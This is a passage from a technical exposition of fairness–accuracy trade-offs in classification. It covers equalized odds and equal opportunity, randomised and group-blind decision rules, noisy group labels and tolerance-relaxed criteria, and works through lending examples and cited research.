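The total error is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR. Replacing both weights with the smaller of π and 1 − π cannot increase this sum, so the error is at least min(π, 1 − π)(1 − TPR + FPR). Since TPR − FPR ≤ |TPR − FPR|, the error is also at least min(π, 1 − π)(1 − |TPR − FPR|), and substituting for |TPR − FPR| gives the bound.

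The term min(π, 1 − π) is the error from giving everyone the more common answer. The bound limits the share of those errors that an equalized-odds classifier can remove. To halve them, a lender must accept a gap in approval rates at least half as large as the gap in base rates. In the first lending example, the base rates were 60% and 30%, and the equalized-odds rule had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15%. Its approval rates differed by 16.5 points, which is 55% of the gap in base rates, so it could remove at most 55% of the errors. Refusing everyone would give an error of 45%, so the bound is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. The rule's actual error was about 22%. When π is below one half, the bound is exact only if the classifier approves no defaulters. When π is above one half, it is exact only if the classifier refuses no repayers.

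On its own, the bound doesn't show that equalized odds costs anything. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, and its approval gap equals the base-rate gap, so the bound is zero. The cost comes from unavoidable error, which limits how far the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate. Since equalized odds makes this difference the same in every group, the group where it is hardest to achieve sets the limit. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, state the limit in terms of accuracy:

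accuracy ≤ max(π, 1 − π) + min(π, 1 − π) × min(d_1, d_2).

Here d_a is the total variation distance between the features of repayers and defaulters in group a, which equals the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any classifier can reach in that group. In the model above, d is 0.80 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2, so the error must be at least 10.6%. The best equalized-odds rule has an error of 13.4%, so the bound accounts for only a small part of the loss in accuracy in this model.

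Matsui Smola and Smola find that, on real data, the group that is harder to predict limits how well a classifier can perform under equalized odds. They used census income data (Adult and ACS PUMS) and records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, with ten random splits of each dataset. The base-rate gaps were 20 points in Adult, 9 in ACS PUMS and 13 in COMPAS. In all 30 cases, the largest difference between TPR and FPR under equalized odds equalled the largest that any threshold on the same score achieved in the harder group. The whole loss on this measure therefore fell on the group that was easier to predict. Because the measure weighs the two error rates equally, the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost.

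Zhong and Tandon estimate their limit on accuracy for three datasets:

| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with no constraint | 80% | 81% | 91% |
| Limit under exact equalized odds | 70% | 72% | 89% |

The difference between the two limits is not the accuracy lost to the constraint, because the best classifier may fall short of either limit. The limits are also uncertain. Zhong and Tandon estimate the distances with neural networks, and if a network misses part of the difference between repayers and defaulters, the limit comes out too low. For COMPAS, their estimated distance is 0.55 for all defendants but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the groups. Pooling the groups can increase the distance only to the extent that their base rates differ, and an increase this large would need base rates at least 23 points apart. Matsui Smola and Smola put the gap between Black and white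 defendants at 13 points, so the estimated drop of more than ten points in the accuracy limit for COMPAS is probably too large.

Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy even when positive and negative cases are equally easy to separate in both groups. This happens in the earlier example with bell curves, where the groups have very different base rates and the most accurate rule violates equal opportunity. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) attributes the trade-off entirely to noisier features in the disadvantaged group, which make its positive and negative cases harder to separate. Its theorem finds no trade-off when the groups are equally separable because it measures separability by Chernoff information, an approximation to the best possible accuracy that ignores base rates.

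To calculate exactly how much accuracy it would lose by satisfying equal opportunity, a lender needs to know how repayment probabilities are distributed in each group. It can then apply the earlier threshold formula and calculate the expected number of mistakes. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the trade-off in this way from soft labels, which record a probability for each person instead of a yes or no. The reliability of the estimate depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

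### When the cost removes all the benefit

The earlier example from Pinzón and colleagues, in which no equal-opportunity classifier is more accurate than a constant answer, is easier to check with 800 applicants:

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Would repay | Change in correct decisions if all are refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, weaker files | 300 | 45% | 135 | +30 |
| Group 1, stronger files | 100 | 75% | 75 | −50 |
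| Group 2, weaker files | 200 | 75% | 150 | −100 |
| Group 2, stronger files | 200 | 80% | 160 | −120 |

Approving everyone gives the correct decision for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. Refusing the 300 weaker applicants in group 1 raises this to 550, or 68.75%, but violates equal opportunity.

Suppose the lender starts by approving everyone and then lowers both true positive rates by one percentage point. In group 1, it does best by refusing 4.7 of the weaker applicants, which adds about 0.5 correct decisions. In group 2, it does best by refusing 4.1 of the weaker applicants, which loses about 2.1. The net loss is 1.6 correct decisions, and each further point loses at least as many, because the lender has already refused the applicants whose refusal reduces accuracy least. The best accuracy under equal opportunity is therefore the 65% the lender gets by approving everyone.

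This result depends on counting both kinds of error equally. If a default cost 1.5 times as much as turning away a repayer, the lender could refuse some applicants in both groups, comply, and do better than it would by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that such populations exist whenever the features can take at least two values. Earlier results had found this conflict only for learning algorithms that also had to satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. The proof gives a recipe. Group 1 contains weak applicants with a chance q_1 of repaying, below one half, and strong applicants with a chance above one half. Everyone in group 2 has the same chance q_3, also above one half. No equal-opportunity classifier beats approving everyone if two conditions hold:

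- q_1 + q_3 is at least 1, so refusing someone in group 2 loses at least as much accuracy as refusing a weak applicant in group 1 gains.
- Group 1 has fewer repayers than q_1 times the number of people in group 2, so the lender must refuse more than one person in group 2 for each weak applicant it refuses in group 1.

In one population generated by this recipe, group 2 makes up 77% of the applicants, and each member has an 89% chance of repaying. Another 13% of the applicants are in group 1 with a 27% chance of repaying, and 10% are in group 1 with an 86% chance. The most accurate classifier is correct 86.5% of the time, but the most accurate one that satisfies equal opportunity approves everyone and is correct 80.6% of the time. The recipe works only if group 2 is the majority, but the example with 800 applicants shows that the conflict can also occur between groups of equal size.

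### Checking whether a population has this problem

The one-point calculation leads to an exact test. Suppose approving everyone is more accurate than refusing everyone. Let r_a be group a's share of all repayers and m_a the lowest chance of repaying in that group. Lowering both true positive rates slightly means refusing people in proportion to r_a/m_a, and each refusal changes the expected number of correct decisions by 1 − 2m_a. The total change is positive exactly when

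r_1/m_1 + r_2/m_2 > 2.

In the example with 800 applicants, the sum is 0.40/0.45 + 0.60/0.75, or about 1.7, so no compliant classifier is more accurate than the constant answer. If refusing everyone is the more accurate constant answer, the test uses M_a, the highest chance in group a, and the condition becomes r_1/M_1 + r_2/M_2 < 2.

Pinzón and colleagues' sufficient condition is that each group includes some people whose probability of repaying is above one half and some whose probability is below it. Any population that meets this condition passes the test, whichever constant answer is better, and their proof constructs the classifier. If refusing everyone is the better constant answer, the lender approves a small fraction of the applicants above one half in each group, choosing the two fractions so that the true positive rates are equal. Each approval is more likely to be right than wrong,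 so accuracy rises. If approving everyone is better, the lender refuses a fraction of the applicants below one half in each group, again choosing the fractions to equalise the true positive rates. The condition is not necessary, and *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024) goes on to characterise when equal opportunity and better-than-trivial accuracy are compatible.

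Meeting the condition guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny. Suppose four of the 200 weaker applicants in group 2 had a 40% chance of repaying instead of 75%. The example would then meet the condition, but the best equal-opportunity classifier would be correct 64.96% of the time, compared with 64.83% for approving everyone. Without the equal-opportunity constraint, the best classifier would be correct 68.7% of the time.

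### Informative but less accurate than a constant answer

These results are consistent with Tang and Zhang's proof that a non-trivial randomised classifier can satisfy equalized odds under mild assumptions. Tang and Zhang call a classifier non-trivial if its decisions carry some information, whereas Pinzón and colleagues also require it to be more accurate than every constant answer.

In the example with 800 applicants, one classifier meets Tang and Zhang's standard. In group 2, the lender approves only the applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, which gives a true positive rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 44%. The lender can reach the same two rates in group 1 by randomising. The classifier satisfies equalized odds and approves repayers slightly more often than defaulters, but it is correct only 53% of the time. Most of the people it refuses would repay, so the lender would be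 correct more often if it approved everyone.

Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so if no equal-opportunity classifier is more accurate than a constant one, no equalized-odds classifier is either. But Pinzón and colleagues' sufficient condition for equal opportunity isn't sufficient for equalized odds. Suppose a quarter of applicants belong to a minority in which half have a 60% chance of repaying and half have a 40% chance. In the majority, 5% have a 60% chance and the rest have a chance of about 7%. The base rates are 50% and 10%, so refusing everyone is correct 80% of the time. Both groups contain people whose chance of repaying is above one half and people whose chance is below it, and the best equal-opportunity classifier is correct 82% of the time, compared with 83.25% without a constraint. Defaulters outnumber repayers by four to one overall, so an equalized-odds classifier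 is more accurate than refusing everyone only if its true positive rate is more than four times its false positive rate. Both groups must have the same rates, and the highest possible ratio in the minority is 1.5, from approving only the applicants with a 60% chance. The most accurate equalized-odds classifier therefore refuses everyone.

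## Feasibility without randomised decisions or group membership

Most of the compliant rules so far used coin flips, the applicant's group, or both. Some lenders can use neither, because customers object to lotteries and the law restricts group-specific thresholds. Losing just one of these tools can mean that only constant rules comply.

### When only constant rules comply

A deterministic classifier gives the same decision to everyone in a group who has the same features. Tang and Zhang prove that it satisfies equalized odds exactly when the feature values it approves cover the same share of repayers in every group, and also the same share of defaulters. If S_a is the set of feature values it approves in group a, the condition for two groups is

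P(X ∈ S_1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(X ∈ S_2 | Y = y, A = 2), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The theorem also requires both decisions to occur in every group, which excludes constant rules even though they satisfy equalized odds. The condition that S_1 and S_2 match on both shares mostly restates the definition of equalized odds in terms of features, but it shows why compliance is rare. A lender chooses the two sets to separate repayers from defaulters, and nothing makes them match on both shares.

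Tang and Zhang construct a population in which they never match. In a lending version with 1,000 applicants, the lender knows each person's group and whether their credit file carries a certain flag. Group 1 has 400 repayers and 200 defaulters, and group 2 has 100 repayers and 300 defaulters. The lender has four deterministic options in each group:

| Whom the lender approves | Group 1: FPR, TPR | Group 2: FPR, TPR |
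|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Applicants with the flag | 40%, 60% | 70%, 20% |
| Applicants without the flag | 60%, 40% | 30%, 80% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The two groups have the same rates only in the first and last rows, so a deterministic lender must approve everybody or nobody, and is correct half the time either way. Requiring only equal opportunity doesn't help, because the groups' true positive rates match only at 0% and 100%.

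A small change to the numbers would remove the problem. If 80% of group 1's repayers and 30% of its defaulters had the flag, the lender could approve flagged applicants in group 1 and unflagged ones in group 2, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. Tang and Zhang also give this example, and see no reason to expect the rates to match like this in real data.

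The conclusion that equalized odds is generally unattainable for deterministic classifiers is right when the features take few values, or when the lender can use only a restricted family of rules, such as one threshold per group. It is too strong when the features are continuous. A lender could then replace a coin flip with a detail unrelated to repayment, such as whether the pence in an applicant's income form an odd number. A rule like this is deterministic only in a technical sense, and few applicants would prefer it to a coin flip. More generally, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that if no single feature value makes up a positive share of any group, deterministic rules can reach every pair of true and false positive rates that randomised rules can.

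### What randomisation adds

Coin flips make a large difference in the flag example:

| Rule | Applicants whose decision involves chance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 70% |
| Best equal-opportunity rule | 280 | 67% |
| Best equalized-odds rule | 400 | 60% |
| Best deterministic rule under either criterion | 0 | 50% |

The equal-opportunity rule approves the flagged applicants in group 1, a random half of the unflagged applicants in group 1, and the unflagged applicants in group 2. The equalized-odds rule approves exactly the flagged applicants in group 1. In group 2 it approves 68% of the unflagged applicants and 28% of the flagged ones.

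Tang and Zhang prove that an informative randomised rule can always satisfy equalized odds if the starting classifier is informative in every group. The most accurate classifier in the flag example does not meet this condition. It approves 80% of all repayers and 40% of all defaulters, so it is informative overall, but it does this by approving everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, so its decisions carry no information about repayment within either group. A lender that kept only those decisions could not derive any informative equalized-odds rule from them.

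The same example illustrates their result that training with the constraint can give a more accurate rule than post-processing a yes-or-no classifier. The best trained rule is correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the best post-processed rule. A lender that had kept the repayment probabilities could also reach 60% by post-processing them.

### Tang and Zhang's experiments

Tang and Zhang drew samples of 500 people from this population and compared two existing methods for training fair classifiers, one deterministic and one randomised. They tuned the deterministic method to minimise its largest gap in error rates. Over ten repetitions, the average gap was 34 points for the deterministic classifier and 3 points for the randomised one, with accuracies of 55% and 54%. An ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 71% and a gap of 100 points.

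The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of randomisation. A deterministic rule that approves flagged applicants in group 1 and unflagged applicants in group 2 has a largest gap of only 20 points and is correct 65% of the time. A standard logistic regression can't express this rule, because the flag shifts its predictions in the same direction in both groups. Some of the 34-point gap may therefore come from the choice of model.

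They also compared five methods on data about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit risk, using logistic regression throughout. The randomised post-processing of Hardt and colleagues violated equalized odds the least, but it did not have the lowest error. This fits the theory, but the methods also differ in other ways.

Further experiments tested numerical predictions, which satisfy equalized odds when they are independent of the group given the true value. On two kinds of simulated data, a statistical test found no violation in 17 of 20 runs when the model received random noise as an extra input, compared with 1 of 20 without it. Both versions had mean squared errors 15 to 20 times those of an unconstrained model. Passing the test is only weak evidence of compliance because noise also makes violations harder to detect. On real crime data from US communities, noise helped a neural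 network but not a linear model.

### The dispute over coin flips

The simplest objection to randomised decisions is that two people with identical files can receive different answers. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* adds that fixed odds ignore relevant differences between people. In its credit-score example, a white applicant with a score of 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, although they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

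The paper proposes replacing the fixed odds with a curve, so that the chance of approval rises smoothly with an applicant's score, from zero at the lower threshold to one at the upper. Every probability of approval is then available to someone in each group. The paper reports that this preserved both accuracy and equalized odds on credit and reoffending data. The original objection still applies, because two people with the same score can receive different decisions.

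Tang and Zhang point out that an applicant in the range where the bank flips coins could ask it to run the model again until the answer is yes. With a 50% chance each time, the applicant would be approved within four attempts 94% of the time. If everyone in that range did this, the bank would in effect approve everyone above the lower threshold, and the rule would generally violate equalized odds. A bank could prevent this by drawing one random number per applicant and keeping it on file.

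Pinzón and colleagues argue that randomness is sometimes the only fair way to share a limited resource that can't be divided. This is convincing when equally qualified people compete for one place, but less so for equalized odds. There, the lender often randomises because its predictions are better for one group, and it may refuse people it has good reason to think would repay.

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that the most accurate equal-opportunity rule needs to randomise decisions for at most one set of applicants in each group, all of whom have the same chance of repaying. If few applicants share a score, this affects few people. The result doesn't cover equalized odds, which in the flag example requires randomising every decision about group 2. The objection to randomised decisions therefore applies mainly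 to equalized odds.

### Rules that cannot use the group

A group-blind rule must give people with the same features the same chance of approval, whatever their group. Changing that chance changes both groups' error rates, so the lender can no longer choose a point in each group's reachable region separately.

In the flag example, no group-blind rule that uses the flag can satisfy even equal opportunity, whether or not it randomises. Suppose the lender approves flagged applicants with probability u and unflagged ones with probability v. The true positive rate is 0.6u + 0.4v in group 1 and 0.2u + 0.8v in group 2. These are equal only if u = v, which means the lender ignores the flag.

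More detailed features make it easier to satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds with an informative rule that ignores group membership. A randomised rule of this kind assigns an approval probability to each feature value. With two groups, equal opportunity imposes one linear equation on these probabilities, and equalized odds imposes two. Approving everyone with the same probability always satisfies these equations. If the features take at least four values, an informative rule that satisfies both equalized odds equations also exists except in special cases, although it may be only slightly better than chance.

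If the features have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, every group-blind rule satisfies equalized odds. This was the case in the earlier example with bell curves, where the lender complied by using the feature alone.

It also costs nothing if the features reveal the group completely, since the lender can then reproduce any group-aware rule. Partial information restores part of this freedom. Suppose the lender in the flag example also knows each applicant's neighbourhood, which indicates the group correctly for a certain share of people, and suppose the mistakes are unrelated to repayment or the flag. The best group-blind equalized-odds rule then has the following accuracy:

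| Share whose neighbourhood indicates their group correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% |
| 70% | 54.9% |
| 90% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 60% |

Applicants can be worse off when their neighbourhood indicates the wrong group. At 90%, a flagged applicant in group 1 is certain to get a loan if their neighbourhood indicates group 1, but has only a 23% chance if it indicates group 2. The lender does not use group membership itself, but it treats people according to the group their neighbourhood indicates.

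### The best group-blind rule

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate group-blind rule for equal opportunity. It resembles the earlier group-specific thresholds, except that the lender replaces the applicant's group with a probability. Let r_a(x) be the chance that a repayer with features x belongs to group a, and suppose group 2 has the lower true positive rate. The lender approves an applicant whose chance of repaying, given the features alone, exceeds

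1/(2 + t[r_2(x)/(w_2π_2) − r_1(x)/(w_1π_1)]).

With the shares from the first lending example and t = 0.05, the threshold is still about 43% for features found only in group 2. It rises to 44% if nine in ten repayers with those features belong to group 2, and to 48% if half do. So the lender adjusts the threshold less when it is less sure which group an applicant belongs to, and usually needs a larger t to close the same gap.

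Menon and Williamson derived a rule of this kind in 2018, as *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) notes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves a version that covers several criteria. All these rules require group labels in the training data. For equalized odds, the lender must also consider which group a defaulter with the same features would probably belong to. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) therefore has the lender predict group and outcome jointly.

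The number t is also roughly how many points of accuracy the lender loses by narrowing the gap by one more point. Hou and Zhang show that t is never above 1 when the lender knows the group. When the lender doesn't know it, t can grow in some populations in inverse proportion to the allowed gap. In one of their simulated populations, the lowest possible error with a gap of at most 8 points was 16.1% for group-aware rules and 26.3% for group-blind ones.

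Using group membership made almost no difference on the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups. With a permitted gap of 4 points, the method had an error of 15.1% with or without it. One reason may be that there was little to correct, since loosening the limit to 10 points reduced the error only to 15.0%. The accuracy lost by not using group membership therefore depends heavily on the population.

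### Noisy or missing group labels

A lender may be free to use group membership but have unreliable records of it. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study a lender that post-processes a yes-or-no classifier using training data with some wrong group labels, then applies the result to people whose groups it knows correctly. They prove that neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates can grow if two conditions hold:

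- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the labels are unrelated to the classifier's decisions.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

If the shares add up to less than 100%, any existing gap shrinks. The guarantee can fail if either condition does not hold, and Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which the violations are small or moderate. The first condition is harder to trust because it could easily fail if a lender guessed race and creditworthiness from the same information. It might hold if the lender guessed race from surnames and creditworthiness from income.

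In the earlier example with groups A and B, suppose a random 20% of the group labels in each group are wrong. The observed gap in true positive rates is then 11.5 points instead of 20, so the lender corrects too little. After the correction, the true gap falls from 20 points to 7.8 in the true positive rate and from 10 to 3.4 in the false positive rate. The total error is 25.2%, compared with 28% under exact equalized odds. Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong group labels never raise the error above its level with correct labels when the groups and outcomes are evenly balanced and the labels are wrong equally often everywhere, at most half the time. In their experiments, this was usually true in other cases too, but not always.

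If the data on outcomes contain no group labels, the lender can't measure the gap directly. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) shows how to calculate the largest violation consistent with the data, using a model that predicts the group from separate data. It also describes the classifiers that minimize this worst case. Equalizing error rates between the predicted groups sometimes produces such a classifier, but in other cases a different correction gives a better guarantee.

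## How a tolerance changes what is feasible

A lender whose true positive rates are 80% and 79.9% fails exact equal opportunity but passes with even a small tolerance. Equal opportunity with tolerance ε requires

|TPR_1 − TPR_2| ≤ ε,

and equalized odds with tolerance ε requires

max(|TPR_1 − TPR_2|, |FPR_1 − FPR_2|) ≤ ε.

With more than two groups, the condition applies to every pair. Woodworth et al. and Cruz and Hardt both relax equalized odds this way. The criteria are exact at ε = 0, and every classifier satisfies them at ε = 1. The lender in the first example, with gaps of 25 and 10 percentage points, satisfies relaxed equalized odds only if ε is at least 0.25.

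### Different ways to measure the gap

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, returns the larger of the two gaps by default but can return their average. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) uses the average. Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which divides the lowest group rate by the highest and by default returns the smaller of the two ratios.

A classifier can pass one version and fail another. The lenders below are invented, and each cell gives the rates for group 1 and then group 2. The limits are 5 points for the gaps and 0.8 for the ratio.

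| | TPR | FPR | Larger gap | Average gap | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious lender | 90%, 86% | 2%, 1% | 4 points, passes | 2.5 points, passes | 0.50, fails |
| Uneven lender | 80%, 71% | 30%, 30% | 9 points, fails | 4.5 points, passes | 0.89, passes |
| Lenient lender | 80%, 72% | 50%, 42% | 8 points, fails | 8 points, fails | 0.84, passes |

The cautious lender approves 2% of defaulters in group 1 and 1% in the other group, so one rate is twice the other but the difference is only one point. A lender whose rates are all below 5% passes a 5-point tolerance however it treats the groups. Comparing the rates as a ratio would reveal the disparity, but the ratio depends on whether approvals or refusals are compared. The cautious lender approves 90% and 86% of repayers, a ratio of 0.96. It refuses 10% and 14% of them, a ratio of 0.71, although the difference is 4 points in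 both cases.

Averages let a small gap in one rate make up for a large gap in the other, as they do for the uneven lender. An average of signed differences is worse, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If group 1's true positive rate is 10 points higher than group 2's and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the signed average is zero, although the classifier is much more accurate for group 1. In a GitHub discussion of Fairlearn's design, one participant was surprised that another toolkit, AIF360, would let differences cancel out.

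A tolerance can also be set on the wrong quantity. Woodworth and colleagues set theirs on rates within each group and outcome, and explain why a limit on shares of the whole population would fail. Suppose repayers from a small group make up 0.5% of all applicants. Refusing all of them changes the share of applicants who are approved repayers from that group by at most 0.5 percentage points, well within a 5-point tolerance. With a limit on the true positive rate, the lender can't ignore a group because it is small, and has a reason to collect enough data about it.

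### From one shared point to nearby points

With a tolerance of ε, the groups no longer have to share one pair of rates. Each group's point can be anywhere in its reachable region, as long as all the points fit inside a square with sides of length ε for equalized odds, or a horizontal band of height ε for equal opportunity.

Jiang and Dobriban use this picture to simplify the calculation. They introduce a central value for each rate and require every group to be within ε/2 of it, so ten groups need ten conditions per rate instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. If the two rates have different tolerances, the square becomes a rectangle.

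Cruz and Hardt write the whole problem as a linear programme. Let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and π the base rate of the whole population. The lender chooses a pair of rates for each group to

minimise c_FP(1 − π)FPR + c_FN π(1 − TPR),

where FPR = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 0)FPR_a and TPR = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 1)TPR_a,

subject to (FPR_a, TPR_a) lying in group a's reachable region for every a, and

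|FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ ε and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ ε for every pair a, b.

A score computed on a finite dataset has an ROC curve with finitely many points, so each group's region is a polygon and all the constraints are linear. Exact equalized odds has two unknowns, the shared rates. The relaxed problem has two unknowns per group, and because error rates may now differ between groups, the groups' base rates affect the answer again. The overall pair (FPR, TPR) no longer has to lie in the overlap of the regions. Cruz and Hardt note that popular software lacked an efficient way to solve the relaxed problem, and they released a package that solves it efficiently, which they also used for their benchmark study.

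In the earlier example with groups A and B, requiring exact equalized odds moves group A from (0.10, 0.80) to group B's point, (0.20, 0.60), and raises the total error from 20.5% to 28%.

With ε = 0.05, group B stays at (0.20, 0.60), and group A moves to (0.15, 0.65), since it only has to be within five points of group B on each coordinate. The error is 25% in group A, 26% in group B and 25.5% overall. Compared with exact equality, the lender approves 25 more of group A's repayers and 25 fewer of its defaulters. It still reverses some of group A's decisions by coin flip, but fewer. It keeps 79% of the original approvals instead of 71%, and turns 8% of the refusals into approvals instead of 14%.

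| Tolerance | Group A under equalized odds: FPR, TPR | Total error, equalized odds | Total error, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20%, 60% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| 5 points | 15%, 65% | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| 10 points | 10%, 70% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| 15 points | 9.4%, 75% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 20 points | 10%, 80% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

Under equalized odds, each point of tolerance reduces the total error by half a point until the tolerance reaches about 11 points. Group A is then on the edge of its reachable region, and only the limit on the true positive rate still matters. From there on, the two criteria give the same total error, and each further point of tolerance reduces it by only about 0.2 points.

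Decisions about group B are the same in every row. The tolerance benefits the lender and the creditworthy people in group A, so in this example it undoes some of the levelling down without making group B worse off.

### Thresholds under a tolerance

If the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, and these chances vary continuously, the best rule for relaxed equal opportunity uses the same kind of thresholds as the exact version, with a smaller adjustment. Number the groups 1 and 0, with group 1 the one that has the higher true positive rate when there is no constraint. Let π_1a be the joint probability of belonging to group a and having a positive outcome. (This is the quantity w_aπ_a in the earlier threshold formula.)

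Approving one more applicant from group a, who has a chance p of repaying, changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If there are n applicants, group a has nπ_1a repayers, so the approval raises the group's true positive rate by p/(nπ_1a) on average. This widens the gap if a = 1 and narrows it if a = 0. The factor 2a − 1 gives the sign of the change in the gap, since it is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0.

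Now put a price λ on the gap, in units of accuracy. One decision is worth 1/n of accuracy, so after multiplying everything by n, approving the applicant is worthwhile if

2p − 1 − λ(2a − 1)p/π_1a > 0.

Solving for p gives the threshold

p > 1/(2 − (2a − 1)λ/π_1a).

This is the earlier formula with λ in place of t, but the lender uses the smallest λ that reduces the gap to ε instead of to zero. No other rule within the tolerance can be more accurate. The threshold rule maximizes accuracy minus λ times the gap, and a more accurate rule with a gap no larger than ε would exceed that maximum. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* proves this using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most sensitive statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms.

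Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the chances of repaying are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in group 1 and from 0% to 60% in group 0. The base rates are 60% and 30%, so π_11 = 0.30 and π_10 = 0.15.

| Tolerance | λ | Thresholds, groups 1 and 0 | TPR, groups 1 and 0 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 62%, 36% | 64%, 64% | 31.1% |
| 5 points | 0.102 | 60%, 37% | 66%, 61% | 30.5% |
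| 10 points | 0.088 | 59%, 39% | 68%, 58% | 30.1% |
| 20 points | 0.061 | 56%, 42% | 72%, 52% | 29.3% |
| 47.6 points or more | 0 | 50%, 50% | 78%, 31% | 28.5% |

λ is the rate at which error rises as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of 5 points it is about 0.10, so narrowing the gap by one more point adds about ten mistakes per 10,000 applicants. λ falls as the tolerance grows, and reaches zero once the tolerance is at least as large as the gap under the most accurate rule. Both thresholds are then one half.

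A lender can find λ by repeatedly halving a range of possible values, because the gap never grows as λ rises. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* shows that λ never has to exceed the larger of π_11 and π_10. In this example the limit is 0.30, at which point group 1's threshold would reach 100% and the lender would approve nobody in that group.

A lender can also build these thresholds into the training data. If a group's target threshold is 60%, the lender gives repayers in that group a weight of 0.4 and defaulters a weight of 0.6. In the weighted data, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying has a 50% chance, so an ordinary classifier with a threshold of one half makes the intended decision. One of the methods in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification* uses this idea, resampling the data instead of changing the thresholds afterwards.

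### Why the last points cost the most

In the table, narrowing the gap from 47.6 points to 20 lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and closing the remaining 20 lowers it by another 1.8. The lender changes its least certain decisions first, so later changes affect applicants about whom it is more certain.

The trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible error at each tolerance, is always convex because rules can be mixed at random. For example, one could toss a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the best rule for a tolerance of 0 and the best rule for a tolerance of 20 points. The mixture has a gap of at most 10 points and an error of about 30.2%, halfway between the errors of the two rules. The best rule for a 10-point tolerance must do at least as well, and its error is 30.1%. The same argument works for any two tolerances and for equalized odds.

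When the features take only finitely many values, the curve consists of straight segments. Pinzón and colleagues prove that the combinations of error and true-positive gap that rules can produce then form a convex polygon, whose corners correspond to deterministic rules. The curve's steepness, λ, is constant along each edge and drops at the corners. The example with groups A and B follows the same pattern under equalized odds, with λ starting at 0.5, then dropping to about 0.22, and then to zero.

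### Two prices for equalized odds

Relaxed equalized odds needs one price for each gap. With λ_T for the true positive rate, λ_F for the false positive rate, and π_0a for the joint probability of group a and a negative outcome, the same reasoning gives the threshold

[1 + (2a − 1)λ_F/π_0a] / [2 − (2a − 1)λ_T/π_1a + (2a − 1)λ_F/π_0a].

Either price can be negative, because the false positive gap may run in the opposite direction to the true positive gap.

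*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification* states that thresholds of this form are optimal for every positive tolerance if the chances vary continuously. This seems too broad. If one group's ROC curve lies far above the other's, points on the two curves are within a small ε of each other only near the corners, where the lender refuses or approves almost everyone. The best rule then places the better-predicted group inside its region rather than on its curve, which no single threshold can do. This happens to group A at a tolerance of 5 points.

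Thresholds alone can satisfy the criterion once the tolerance is wide enough for each group's error rates to lie on its own ROC curve. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equalized odds requires randomisation, but a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need for it. For a lender that can't randomise its decisions, this may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

### When exact equality leaves only constant rules

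In the example with 800 applicants from Pinzón and colleagues, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly is more accurate than approving everyone, which is correct 65% of the time. With a tolerance, the lender can refuse some of the 300 applicants in group 1 who have a 45% chance of repaying. Each refusal adds 0.1 correct decisions on average and turns away 0.45 of the group's 210 expected repayers. To open a gap of ε, the lender refuses 210ε/0.45, or about 467ε, applicants. That adds 46.7ε correct decisions out of 800, so the best accuracy is about

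0.65 + 0.058ε.

This holds until ε reaches 0.64. By then the lender has refused all 300 and reached 68.75%, the highest accuracy possible without a constraint.

Even the smallest tolerance lets the lender be slightly more accurate than it would be by giving every applicant the same answer. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender refuses about 23 applicants and is correct 65.3% of the time. Recovering half of the lost accuracy requires a tolerance of 32 points, which few people would call roughly equal treatment.

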